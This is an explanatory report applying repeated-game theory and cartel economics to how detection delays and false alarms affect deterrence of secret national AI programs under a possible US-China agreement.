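# Detection Delay and Noisy Evidence in Deterring Secret AI Programs

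## What is a secret AI program, and why does deterring one depend on detection?

A secret AI program is a project in which a state develops artificial intelligence beyond a limit it has agreed to, while appearing to keep to that limit. The concern is frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, which developers train on very large numbers of specialised chips. The leader in frontier AI may gain military and economic power, so each party to an agreement has reason to fear that another will keep building in secret. The other parties can deter a state from running a secret program if it expects them to detect the program and impose a penalty that outweighs the gains. Economists have studied a similar problem in cartels, groups of firms that agree to limit output, where each firm can profit by secretly selling more.

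An agreement of this kind could take two forms. Under a restraint agreement, members would promise not to train systems above a set level of capability, and probably also to declare their AI chips and to train only in data centres that the others can inspect. Under a joint project, they would develop frontier systems together and promise not to run rival national efforts. In both cases, keeping the promise is *restraint*, and breaking it while seeming to keep it is a *secret advance*. If all sides develop without limits, they are in a *race*. Open withdrawal differs from a secret advance because a state that announces its departure warns the others, so they don't have to detect it themselves.

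### Where the diplomacy stands

At the start of December 2026, no binding international agreement limits how far a state may take frontier AI. In September the United States and China, the two leading developers, announced a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The two governments had held a first round of talks shortly before, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. The agenda does not include limits on development. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that it covered testing advanced models before release, keeping humans in command, and the alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

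Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Trump also spoke of "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that neither their content nor a date for negotiating them was public. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the military understanding would work in practice.

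Wider efforts are at an even earlier stage. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 group of large economies to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI in November 2027. One of its four safeguards, listed in IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, would let independent experts assess how well companies manage risk. That would provide a check on companies but do little about a government that conceals its own project. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reports that the US government planned to press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies.

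The most detailed picture of what a real limit might look like comes from outside government. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario it recommends rather than predicts, in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence until 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by a writer who contributed some of the scenario's text, explains how the plan would work. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, locate all the existing ones, and move those into licensed data centres that each side may audit. Companies keep training AI there under a capability ceiling, which both countries raise together at the same rate. The plan assumes that neither government trusts the other and that each will cheat as far as it can, in practice by keeping some chips out of the count. The group thinks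 inspectors could trace 98.5% of the existing chips.

### The dilemma in numbers

A state that wanted the agreement might still break it for two reasons. The first is to gain the lead. Trump described the stakes as "Whoever wins SI wins", a remark that Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) quotes from CBS News. The second is fear that its partner is cheating, which would leave it as the only one holding back.

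Game theorists model both motives with the prisoners' dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by breaking a bargain, whatever the other does, but both do better if both keep it than if both break it. Suppose two states, A and B, each choose every month between restraint and a secret advance. The table shows the points each state gets from each outcome, with A's points first.

| | B keeps restraint | B secretly advances |
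|---|---|---|
| **A keeps restraint** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A secretly advances** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B complies, A gets 5 points by cheating and 3 by complying. If B cheats, A gets 1 by cheating and 0 by complying. A does better by cheating whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so the two end up in a race and get 1 point each instead of the 3 they would get if both complied. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. The dilemma depends only on their order (5 > 3 > 1 > 0), but the thresholds that follow depend on their size.

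The order of these payoffs may be wrong. If a government believed that an uncontrolled system would endanger its own builder, it might value a secret advance at 2 instead of 5. It would then lose by cheating on a compliant partner, but it would still race if it expected the other side to race, so the agreement would need reassurance more than threats. A participant in the online discussion of Plan A under the AI Futures Project's announcement raised this possibility for a case where both governments know how to build superintelligence cheaply and could run it unseen. He thought mutual abstention was possible there, but that it would take far more conviction about the danger than signing the original deal had. The payoffs may also differ between the two sides, which the symmetric table leaves out. Astral Codex Ten reports the argument that China would gain from an enforced tie because it is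 behind, which suggests that Beijing would value mutual restraint more than Washington would.

### Repetition and the weight of next month

If states played the game only once, they would have no reason for restraint. But they face each other month after month, so a state that cheats today can lose the benefits of cooperation later. How much that loss matters depends on the *discount factor*, δ (delta), which is the weight a state gives to next month's payoff relative to this month's. If δ is 0.98, a point next month is worth 0.98 points now, and a point a year away is worth about 0.78.

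δ is lower when a country is impatient, or when the relationship may end before next month, leaving no future cooperation to lose. For international agreements, the second effect is probably larger. Astral Codex Ten gives the collapse of the deal as the biggest risk of moving too slowly under Plan A. It notes that the START and New START nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow held for some decades before Russia's war in Ukraine strained them and the last one expired in 2026, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. An agreement with an expected life of two years has about a 1 in 24 chance of ending in any month, which alone lowers δ to about 0.96. For an expected life of thirty years, the figure is 0.997. Current relations between the United States and China give no clear indication of how long an agreement would last. Their trade truce runs only to 10 January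 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, but the two leaders have met three times in 2026 and plan to meet again in December.

The simplest threat of future retaliation is the *permanent trigger strategy*. Each state shows restraint as long as both have always done so. After the first secret advance, both race forever. Suppose that every secret advance is detected immediately, so the race begins the following month.

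A state that keeps restraint earns 3 points every month. With later months discounted, the total is

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ).

A state that cheats earns 5 in the first month and 1 in every month after it:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ / (1 − δ).

Restraint is the better choice when the first total is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, or 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, and therefore

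δ ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5.

The numerator is the one-month gain from cheating, and the denominator is the cheater's payoff minus the payoff in a race. At δ = 0.98 the condition holds easily, because restraint is worth 150 points and cheating is worth 54. The cheater gains 2 points in the first month but gives up 2 points every month after that, a loss with a present value of 98.

The threshold of 0.5 is very low for a monthly discount factor. If the risk of collapse were the only reason to discount, a factor of 0.5 would mean that members expected the agreement to last two months. Restraint also withstands much larger temptations. At δ = 0.98, a secret advance would have to yield 101 points in its single undetected month, against 3 for restraint, for cheating to break even. A payoff that large looks less like an ordinary lead than a *breakout*, an advance so decisive that the game stops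 and no later punishment can reach the winner.

The states must also be willing to carry out the threat. In a narrow sense they are, because once the other side races, racing earns 1 and restraint earns 0. But both would rather return to 3 points each, and a state that expects to be forgiven has little reason to fear cheating. Restraint is also only one possible outcome. A permanent race from the first month is equally consistent with the model, since neither state gains by being the only one to hold back. An end date that everyone knows is a bigger problem. Both states cheat in the last month because they have no future cooperation to protect. Knowing that, they also cheat in the month before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month. The model therefore needs an agreement that might end at any time but has no fixed last month.

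### From the act to the response

The phrase "at once" in the derivation above contains a large unstated assumption. Several things have to happen in order for a secret advance in one month to lead to a race in the next.

A secret AI program can be detected only if it leaves a trace. Training a frontier system today takes so many chips and so much electricity that the largest sites are hard to hide. Astral Codex Ten uses this fact, along with chip makers' sales records, to explain how inspectors could find most existing hardware. But according to the same essay, secret programs will leave less evidence as chips and algorithms improve. Once a dangerous system can be trained on a university laboratory's equipment, a few scattered machines would be enough. People disagree about how soon that might happen. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic objected that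 the plan did nothing to slow the search for more efficient learning algorithms. Someone replied that the objection was overstated because the plan includes attempts to slow algorithmic progress.

Someone must then notice the trace. Unusual power use at an industrial site is evidence only if an inspector or analyst looks at it and knows what normal use would be. Audits and declared data centres help most at this stage, because they give inspectors a baseline for spotting undeclared activity.

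Detecting an activity doesn't establish who did it or whether it broke the agreement. Attribution can come well after detection, even when the effects are plain. After a cyberattack took services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions offline in November 2026, the government quickly concluded that the attackers had used AI tools, yet IBTimes UK reported that investigators had not established who was responsible. A secret AI program is harder to deal with in one respect, because no victim sees any damage while the work goes on. An undeclared cluster of chips might also belong to a private company acting without its government's knowledge, and the punishment would then fall on a state that had kept the agreement.

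Finally, the response must take effect. A government has to decide to act, perhaps persuade allies, and then do something that lowers the cheater's payoff. If the punishment is a race, the honest state has to restart work it had held back, and the cheater stays ahead until the honest state catches up. In the table, the cheater's payoff falls from 5 to 1 as soon as the punishment begins, but in practice it would fall gradually over the months the honest state needs to rebuild its effort.

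A weakness at any step makes the whole chain less reliable. If each of the four steps succeeds nine times in ten, given that the one before it has succeeded, the whole chain succeeds about 66% of the time. The delays also add up. If the trace takes two months to appear, noticing it takes one, attribution takes three and the response takes four, the cheater has an advantage for ten months, compared with one month in the simple model. This total is the *detection lag*, the time from the start of a secret advance to the moment the others' response takes effect. It includes political hesitation as well as the work of intelligence agencies, so better satellites shorten only part of it.

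### Late evidence and unreliable evidence

Evidence can fail a treaty by arriving late or by being wrong, and the two failures do different damage.

When evidence is certain but slow, a cheater collects 5 points instead of 3 for longer, and the race that follows matters less to the cheater because it is further off. The delay hurts honest members only if it is long enough to make cheating worthwhile. If nobody cheats, the agreement is worth 150 points to each member at δ = 0.98, whether proof takes one month or six.

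When evidence is unreliable, states can miss cheating or accuse a state that has complied. Missing a cheat has much the same effect as detecting it late, because a state that escapes notice this month may still be caught the next. But under the permanent trigger strategy, one false accusation starts a race that never ends, so the agreement is worth less than 150 points to its members even if they all comply. This also weakens deterrence, because a state has less to lose by breaking an agreement that an error may soon destroy anyway.

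The remedies for slow detection and false alarms conflict. A shorter punishment does less harm to honest members after a false alarm, but it also makes cheating more attractive to a state that expects months of advantage before anyone responds. Waiting three months for a second source makes an accusation less likely to be wrong, but it also gives a real cheater that much more time.

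## How does a detection delay weaken deterrence?

To measure how much slow evidence alone weakens deterrence, suppose that nobody mistakes an honest state for a cheat, payoffs stay the same from month to month, and proof of cheating always leads to a permanent race.

### A fixed lag

Let the detection lag be exactly L months. State A begins a secret advance in month 0, while B knows nothing and keeps restraint. A earns 5 points a month until the race begins in month L, and 1 point a month from then on. It has no reason to stop cheating partway. Its first month of cheating has already made the race certain, and each further month of secret advance pays 2 points more than restraint. A's discounted total is therefore

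5(1 + δ + … + δ^(L−1)) + δ^L(1 + δ + δ² + …) = (5 − 4δ^L) / (1 − δ).

Restraint is still worth 3 / (1 − δ), so A keeps the agreement if 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ^L, or

δ^L ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5.

This is the earlier condition with δ^L in place of δ. The term δ^L is the *effective discount factor*, the weight A gives today to the moment when punishment begins. At δ = 0.98 and a lag of 12 months it is 0.785, so A is as hard to deter as a much less patient state that would face the race next month. The factor falls to 0.616 at 24 months and 0.483 at 36, crossing 0.5 at ln 0.5 / ln 0.98, or about 34 months. Cheating is worth 149.4 points at a lag of 34 months, just under the 150 from restraint, and 151.4 at 35 months.

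With a one-month detection lag, A gains 2 points and gives up 98. With a one-year lag, it gains 21.5 and gives up 78.5, and with a two-year lag, it gains 38.4 and gives up 61.6. The gain exceeds the loss once the lag is slightly longer than 34 months.

The lag also narrows the range of agreements that threats can support. In the table below, δ is 0.98 except in the last column. The third column varies the value of restraint, holding a secret advance at 5 and a race at 1. The fourth varies the value of a secret advance, holding restraint at 3 and a race at 1. The last column gives the lowest δ at which threats can support an agreement under the original payoffs.

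| Lag in months | Effective discount factor | Lowest restraint payoff that deters | Highest secret-advance payoff deterred | Lowest δ that deters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.980 | 1.08 | 101 | 0.500 |
| 6 | 0.886 | 1.46 | 18.5 | 0.891 |
| 12 | 0.785 | 1.86 | 10.3 | 0.944 |
| 24 | 0.616 | 2.54 | 6.2 | 0.972 |
| 36 | 0.483 | 3.07 | 4.9 | 0.981 |
| 60 | 0.298 | 3.81 | 3.8 | 0.989 |

With a one-month lag, almost any agreement that is better than a race can last. As the lag grows, modest agreements fail first. An agreement that gives each member 2 points a month, twice what a race gives, could last with a lag of 14 months but not two years. Agreements lose the ability to withstand very large temptations even sooner, since most of the fall from 101 comes within the first six months of lag.

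Political scientists have used the same condition for treaties in general. Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) models two states that bargain over a deal and then play a repeated prisoners' dilemma in which neither can detect or answer a violation for a set time. His condition compares that delay, multiplied by the states' discount rate, with the logarithm of a ratio of payoffs. With the payoffs used here, the ratio is 2, which again gives 34 months.

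Fearon's version also covers unequal deals. The state with the smaller share gains more by cheating, so its incentives determine how long a detection lag the deal can survive. If an agreement gave one side 3.5 points a month and the other 2.5, the favoured side would comply with a lag of up to 48 months, but the other only up to 23. An AI agreement that froze one country's lead could need much faster detection than an even one, although both sides would prefer the unequal agreement to a race.

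He also concludes that states which expect enforcement to fail have no incentive to negotiate seriously. This may be why the current talks between Washington and Beijing don't include limits on development, though another possible reason is that neither government wants them.

The same calculation applies to cartels. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, considers two firms that share a market at a high price. A firm that undercuts its rival doubles its profit for T periods before the rival can react, and a price war then reduces both profits to zero. The firms can sustain the high price only if δ is at least (1/2)^(1/T), which matches the last column of the table. The report gives the example of the US government buying vaccines in bulk. Bulk buying means fewer auctions, so a cartel must wait longer to punish a member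 that underbids, and the larger contracts make underbidding more tempting. The report adds that even detailed market data may be of little help to a cartel if it arrives late.

Greater patience can make up for any fixed lag in this model, because δ^L approaches 1 as δ does. *Delayed perfect monitoring in repeated games* (2013) extends this to players who learn of one another's actions after different delays. But the result depends on how long the punishment can last. *Collusion sustainability with optimal punishments and detection lags* (Ciarreta and Gutiérrez-Hita, 2013) replaces the endless price war with one very harsh period, after which the firms cooperate again. For two firms, the lowest discount factor that sustains the cartel rises from 0.461 at a lag of one period to 0.885 at 17 and 0.999 at 270. Five firms need 0.990 at a lag of seven periods, and at 14 no degree of patience is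 enough. A cheater's extra profit grows with the lag, but the harm from a single period of punishment is limited because firms will refuse to take part if it is too harsh. A permanent race has no such limit, since a patient state counts every later month of it. Members that plan to resume cooperation soon after punishing a cheater therefore need to detect cheating quickly.

### Detection at a random time

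Intelligence agencies find secret programs at unpredictable times, so suppose instead that the others catch A with probability p in each month that it cheats. If they catch A, the race begins the following month. If they don't, A starts the next month in the same position as before.

Call the effective discount factor x. After one month, which brings in the factor δ, either the race begins or A starts over, so

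x = δ[p + (1 − p)x], which gives x = δp / (1 − δ(1 − p)).

Setting x ≥ 0.5 and solving for p gives p ≥ (1 − δ) / δ. At δ = 0.98, the others need at least a 2.04% chance of catching the program each month. A simpler calculation gives the same figure. One month of cheating gains A 2 points but carries a probability p of losing 98, so A doesn't benefit if 98p is at least 2. This calculation also applies if A cheats for one month and then stops, so the threshold is the same for short and long secret programs.

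A monthly detection chance of 2.04% is enough for deterrence even though the average wait is 49 months, while a fixed lag of 35 months is already too long. If A knew that the others would respond after exactly 49 months, its effective discount factor would be 0.372, well below the 0.5 needed for deterrence. With an average wait of 36 months, the factor is 0.576 if the wait is random and 0.483 if it is fixed.

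The difference arises because catching a program early strengthens deterrence more than catching it equally late weakens it. Suppose a response that is certain to come after 24 months is replaced by one that is equally likely to come after 12 or 36 months. Coming 12 months early raises the effective discount factor by 0.169, while coming 12 months late lowers it by only 0.133, because each extra month of successful cheating lies further away and is worth less to A today. With a 2.04% monthly chance of detection, the others catch about 22% of secret programs within a year and half of them within 34 months. The 36% that last longer than 49 months raise the average time to detection, but they add little to the value of cheating for a state deciding now.

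This advantage depends on leaders weighing the future in the consistent way that δ describes. *Monotone additive statistics* (2021) points out that such a person prefers a prize at a random date to the same prize at the average date. By the same reasoning, that person fears a randomly timed penalty more than one that is sure to come on the average date. Real people are less consistent. In an experiment by DeJarnette and colleagues, which the paper cites, subjects made five choices involving uncertain dates. Only 2.9% always preferred the uncertain date, and 12.4% always avoided it. The subjects were not governments and the choices offered rewards, so the experiment is weak evidence of how a cabinet would judge the risk of exposure. Still, it makes the gap between 34 and 49 months look less reliable than the formula suggests.

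### One formula for any delay

Both cases follow from a single rule. Let τ (tau) be the number of months until the punishment takes effect. For any particular τ, cheating is worth (5 − 4δ^τ) / (1 − δ). A state that doesn't know τ in advance averages over the possibilities, so what matters is the expected value of δ^τ:

effective discount factor = E[δ^τ].

Restraint holds when this expected value is at least 0.5. The value is δ^L for a fixed lag L, and δp / (1 − δ(1 − p)) for a constant monthly chance of detection p.

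The rule also covers programs that nobody ever finds, for which δ^τ is zero. *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2011) includes this possibility in its study of randomly delayed signals. If the others respond either after 12 months or never, they need a 64% chance of finding the program to deter it. If they respond either after 24 months or never, they need an 81% chance. A state can therefore be deterred even if it has a fair chance of never being caught, provided that it would otherwise be caught early.

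Real delays combine both kinds, because finding a program may depend on luck but the work that follows always takes time. In the earlier example of a ten-month lag, noticing the trace took one month and everything else took nine. If noticing becomes random while the remaining nine months stay fixed, the others need a 3.06% chance of noticing each month, up from 2.04%, and the longest average wait that still deters falls from 49 months to 33. Faster attribution or a response agreed in advance would recover some of that time without better surveillance.

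The formula is also useful when inspectors can estimate only the average wait. Because discounting gives early detection more weight, the expected value of δ^τ is at least δ raised to the average τ. Deterrence therefore holds in the example if the average wait is 34 months or less, however much individual waits vary. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) derives a limit of this kind for players who test one another's behaviour statistically and punish once they have enough evidence. Its limit on the expected time to detection depends on how far the cheater departs from the agreed behaviour. A small secret program that stays close to normal activity would probably take longer to find than a large one, so using a single detection lag for all programs is a simplification. The paper treats wrongful punishment as a separate error, which does not occur when detection is slow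 but certain.

### When the relationship may end soon

So far the example has held δ at 0.98, but δ already includes the chance that the relationship will end. Ivaldi and colleagues separate that chance from ordinary discounting of future profits. In one version of their model, an outside innovator enters the market in each period with probability ρ (rho) and drives out both members of the cartel. Because of this risk, the firms behave as if their discount factor were (1 − ρ)δ.

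Advanced AI could have a similar effect on an agreement between states, because a government might expect AI to become so powerful within a few years that the agreement no longer matters. The table assumes this is equally likely to happen in any month and adds that chance to the discounting already in δ = 0.98.

| Expected wait for AI that ends the bargain | Resulting δ | Longest fixed lag that deters | Lowest monthly chance of detection that deters |
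|---|---|---|---|
| No such event | 0.980 | 34 months | 2.0% |
| 5 years | 0.964 | 18 months | 3.8% |
| 3 years | 0.953 | 14 months | 5.0% |
| 2 years | 0.939 | 11 months | 6.5% |
| 18 months | 0.926 | 8 months | 8.0% |
| 1 year | 0.898 | 6 months | 11.3% |

A detection lag weakens deterrence more when governments expect powerful AI soon, because they then discount the future more heavily. An agreement can survive a fixed lag of L months only if L × (−ln δ) is no more than ln 2, where −ln δ is the monthly discount rate, so doubling that rate halves the longest tolerable lag. Inspectors who take ten months to trigger a response would leave a comfortable margin if powerful AI were not in prospect, but they would be too slow if both governments expected it in 18 months.

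The relevant timeline is how long such AI would take to arrive with the agreement in force. An agreement that works would postpone its arrival, so a compliant member should count only developments that the agreement does not control, such as a breakthrough in a third country. The wait could be long even if an unrestrained race would produce such AI quickly.

The danger of the race also matters. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models it as a monthly hazard, the chance that a catastrophe happens this month if it hasn't happened already. A hazard of 1% a month adds up to about an 11% chance over a year. In his main scenario, a full-speed advance from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. He takes both figures from the AI Futures Project and uses them as illustrative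 inputs, not estimates.

A hazard that exists only when states advance has the opposite effect from ρ, because restraint avoids it. Suppose that a secret advance and a race each carry a 1% monthly chance of a catastrophe that reduces all later payoffs to zero. Cheating is then worth less in every month, and the longest fixed detection lag that still deters it rises from 34 months to 66. If only an open race carries this risk, the limit is 38 months.

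*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a fuller model of two AI firms. Each firm chooses how fast to develop, and disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's capabilities run ahead of safety. A higher hazard makes it easier to sustain a slow pace. When the firms can hide new capabilities for a fixed time, restraint becomes harder to sustain, because a longer delay lets a cheater build a larger lead before its rival can react. Fudenberg and Koh think their results may also apply to U.S.-China competition. For governments, deterrence depends heavily on whether leaders believe their own secret program is dangerous. A leader who fears only the other side's program would not count the hazard during the months of undetected cheating, and counting that hazard accounts for most of the gain from 34 to 66 months.

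In Fearon's model, states that care more about the future hold out longer for better terms, because they expect to live with those terms for longer. The average delay before agreement is inversely proportional to the discount rate. Governments that expect powerful AI soon might therefore sign sooner, but their agreement would need quicker detection to survive.

### Payoffs that change during the lag

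Assuming constant payoffs leaves out the growing importance of AI. If all payoffs grew by 1% a month, the effect would be the same as multiplying δ by 1.01, as Ivaldi and colleagues derive for growing markets. The longest tolerable lag would rise from 34 months to 67, because a cheater would be risking cooperation that was worth more each month.

But a secret program may become more valuable as its lead widens, while the payoff from restraint stays the same. If the monthly payoff from a secret advance started at 5 and rose by only 0.1 each month, the longest tolerable lag would fall to 24 months. Punishment may also take effect gradually. If the honest state needed a year to catch up after its response began, and the cheater's payoff fell in equal steps over that year, the response would have to begin within 28 months instead of 34.

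In all these cases, late punishment still hurts the cheater. Gan calls the time a country has to act on a secret advance the response window. If a program that stayed hidden until this window closed could win a lead that no later race would undo, punishment after that point would no longer hurt the cheater.

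## How can cooperation survive when honest behaviour sometimes looks like cheating?

Even a state that keeps an AI agreement will leave traces that look suspicious. A data centre may draw unusual power because a weather agency is running a large simulation, and clerical mistakes can remove chips from official records. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors would be unable to account for 1.5% of existing chips even if no government had hidden any. The agreement would soon collapse if members treated every such sign as proof of cheating, but a cheater would have nothing to fear if they ignored all of them. Members of price-fixing cartels face the same problem because they can't see what their partners charge.

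### Inferring a secret price cut

In *A Theory of Oligopoly*, Stigler (1964) argued that a cartel's survival depends on the information its members have. If they detect price cuts slowly and incompletely, they must set the price only a little above the competitive level, so that cheating gains them little.

Sometimes cartel members hear about another member's secret discount. If each customer who gets a discount independently has a probability p of revealing it, the chance that the other members learn of at least one of n discounts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 1%, that chance is 63% for 100 customers and almost 100% for 1,000. Stigler concluded that cartels can hold their price to small buyers more easily than to large ones, because a cheater needs only a few large buyers and so is less likely to be exposed. By the same arithmetic, a secret AI program would be more likely to be discovered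 if it depended on many outside suppliers.

If no customer talks, sellers have to infer cheating from lost business. Customers change suppliers for many reasons, so a seller needs a rule for deciding when a loss is too large to be chance. In one of Stigler's calculations, a seller suspects a rival when the seller loses more old customers than usual and the rival gains more of them than its normal share, each by at least one standard deviation (the typical size of a random fluctuation). Chance alone would produce both about 10% of the time.

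A cheater can stay below this threshold and still gain a lot. With ten sellers, 100 buyers and a 90% chance that a buyer returns to its usual seller, a cheater could take enough business from each rival to raise its own sales by 5.4%, or about 50% in total, without arousing suspicion. If the nine rivals pooled their records, it could gain only about 29% undetected. Stigler warned that pooling gets more expensive as more firms join and that one of the firms supplying records might be the cheater. An AI agreement that relied on its members' intelligence reports would have the same weakness.

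Random variation also delays detection. Carlton and Peltzman (2010), in *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly*, imagine six sellers and 60 buyers who each choose a seller every week by rolling a die. Each seller expects ten sales a week but will make fewer than eight in about one week in five, even if nobody cheats. If a rival's secret discount cut a seller's average from ten to nine, the seller would need about 33 weeks of records before the total shortfall reached two standard deviations, a common standard for ruling out chance, because weekly sales typically fluctuate by about 2.9. Noisier evidence therefore means a longer detection lag, unless members are willing to act on weaker evidence.

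According to Carlton and Peltzman, price cuts are easier to detect when there are fewer sellers and customers are loyal, and harder to detect when buyers place large orders or total demand moves unpredictably. Stigler adds that governments make price cuts easy to detect when they open sealed bids in public. A comparable step for AI would be to publish declared computing capacity and open it to inspection. Inspectors would probably find undeclared work more easily when legitimate computing was steady than during a building boom.

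Stigler was less specific about what cartel members should do once they suspect cheating. Carlton and Peltzman note that he did not discuss a cartel that alternates between high prices and periods of competition, although his theory contains the elements needed to describe one.

### Why firms fight price wars when nobody has cheated

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel in which several firms sell identical goods and each chooses its output in secret. The market price depends on total output and on random changes in demand that no firm observes. Every firm sees the price, but a low price could result from either a firm overproducing or weak demand. This is called *imperfect public monitoring* because all the firms receive the same signal, but it doesn't show for certain what any of them did.

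The firms agree to restrict output and choose a *trigger price*. If the market price falls below it, they all return to ordinary competitive output for a fixed number of periods (T − 1 in Green and Porter's notation). They then restrict output again until the price next falls below the trigger.

Let γ be a firm's expected profit in a period of cooperation and d its expected profit in a price war. Let F be the probability that the price falls below the trigger in a period of cooperation. With discount factor δ, membership is worth

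V = d / (1 − δ) + (γ − d) / (1 − δ + (δ − δ^T)F).

The first part is what the firm would earn if the price war never ended. The second is the extra value of cooperation, which shrinks as wars become more frequent or last longer.

A firm that produces a little more than its share raises its profit in that period, but it also raises F. For restraint to be its best choice, the two effects must balance:

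extra profit now × (1 − δ + (δ − δ^T)F) = extra risk of a war × (δ − δ^T)(γ − d).

If the extra profit from producing one more unit outweighed the extra risk, every firm would overproduce and the agreement would fail.

The threat of a price war deters cheating in this cartel, but price wars still happen. Green and Porter write that "no firm ever defects from the cartel". Every firm can work out that its rivals have no reason to overproduce, so it knows that weak demand caused any low price. In the model, firms fight the war anyway for two reasons. A firm would lose by holding back alone while the others compete. And if firms routinely forgave low prices, overproducing would carry no risk, so members would start to cheat in normal periods.

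In Green and Porter's numerical example, the price has a 2.5% chance of falling below the trigger each week, and a price war lasts ten weeks. Cooperation lasts 40 weeks on average, so the firms spend about a fifth of their time in price wars. These numbers are close to estimates for an American rail cartel of the 1880s. In this model, price wars help keep the cartel together, though observers had usually read them as signs that a cartel was breaking down. An AI agreement designed the same way could also go through occasional suspensions that were not evidence of cheating or failure.

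### A noisy alarm for an AI agreement

The same reasoning applies to the two states with the payoffs used earlier. Suppose an inspectorate reviews the evidence every month and either raises an alarm or doesn't, and both states see the result. The probability of an alarm is α (alpha), the *false-alarm rate*, if both states kept the agreement that month, and β (beta), the *detection rate*, if one of them cheated. The *likelihood ratio*, β/α, is how many times as likely an alarm is when one state cheats as when both comply.

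Start with the harshest rule, under which the first alarm begins a permanent race. Such a race is worth 1 / (1 − δ), or 50 points at δ = 0.98. Let S be the amount by which the agreement is worth more than that. Each month of restraint yields 2 points more than a month of racing, and the agreement survives into the next month with probability 1 − α. Therefore

S = 2 + δ(1 − α)S, which gives S = 2 / (1 − δ(1 − α)).

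A state that cheats for one month gains 2 points immediately, and the probability that it loses S rises from α to β. It keeps the agreement if

δ(β − α)S ≥ 2.

As with random detection, the threshold is the same for longer programs.

For other payoffs, let k be the one-month gain from cheating divided by the monthly loss from punishment. Substituting for S and rearranging gives

β ≥ α(1 + k) + k(1 − δ)/δ.

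In the running example, k = (5 − 3) / (3 − 1) = 1. Without false alarms, the detection rate must be at least 2.04% a month, which is the earlier result for random detection. A false-alarm rate of 1% raises this minimum to 4.04%. Each extra percentage point of false alarms adds two points to the required detection rate, because false alarms narrow the gap between complying and cheating and also reduce the value of the agreement that a cheater would lose.

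| False-alarm rate per month | Average months before a false alarm | Lowest detection rate that deters | Value of the agreement if nobody cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | never | 2.04% | 150 |
| 0.5% | 200 | 3.04% | 130 |
| 1% | 100 | 4.04% | 117 |
| 2% | 50 | 6.04% | 101 |
| 5% | 20 | 12.04% | 79 |
| 10% | 10 | 22.04% | 67 |

Even in the 1% row, the members have only about a 30% chance of going ten years without a false alarm. In the bottom row, the agreement is worth only 17 points more than racing from the start, although the alarm can still deter cheating if the detection rate is high enough.

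Greater patience reduces only the second part of the condition, k(1 − δ)/δ, which approaches zero as δ approaches 1. The first part does not depend on δ, so the likelihood ratio must always exceed 1 + k, or 2 in this example. An alarm with a 10% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate could not deter cheating at any discount factor below 1. Late but certain evidence has no such limit under a permanent race. A larger temptation raises the minimum likelihood ratio. If a secret advance were worth 9 points a month instead of 5, k would be 3, the likelihood ratio would have to exceed 4, and the detection rate at 1% false alarms would have to be at least 10.1%.

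A simplified version of Green and Porter's model, from MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, provides a check on the condition. Two firms charge the same high price, and in each period demand vanishes with probability α. A firm with no customers can't tell whether demand vanished or its rival undercut it. Undercutting always leaves the rival with no sales, so β is 1, and the gain from undercutting equals the profit lost in a period of price war, so k is also 1. If the firms are very patient, the condition then requires α to be below one half, which matches the limit in the slides.

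Patience can make a permanent race a worse choice of punishment. Slides from another MIT OpenCourseWare course show that the average payoff under permanent punishment falls towards the punishment payoff as δ approaches 1. With a 1% false-alarm rate, the agreement is worth the equivalent of 2.34 points a month at δ = 0.98, but only 1.33 at δ = 0.998. A very patient state cares about the distant future, and by then a false alarm will almost certainly have ended the agreement.

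### How long should the race last?

Suppose instead that an alarm starts a race of N months, after which both states return to restraint. An alarm now costs them only a fraction of S, because they recover the agreement later. That fraction is 1 − δ^N, which is 0.18 for a ten-month race and 0.38 for two years. The condition becomes

β ≥ α(1 + k) + k(1 − δ) / (δ(1 − δ^N)).

A shorter race increases the last term, so inspectors need a higher detection rate. The length of the race doesn't affect the first term, so an alarm whose likelihood ratio is below 1 + k won't work at any length.

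With a false-alarm rate of 1% and a detection rate of 10%, a race of 15 months is long enough to deter cheating. The agreement is worth 139 points if nobody cheats, compared with 117 under a permanent race. With a 20% detection rate, six months are enough and the agreement is worth 145. With a 5% detection rate, the race has to last 57 months and the value falls to 125. Better detection allows a shorter race, so false alarms do less damage.

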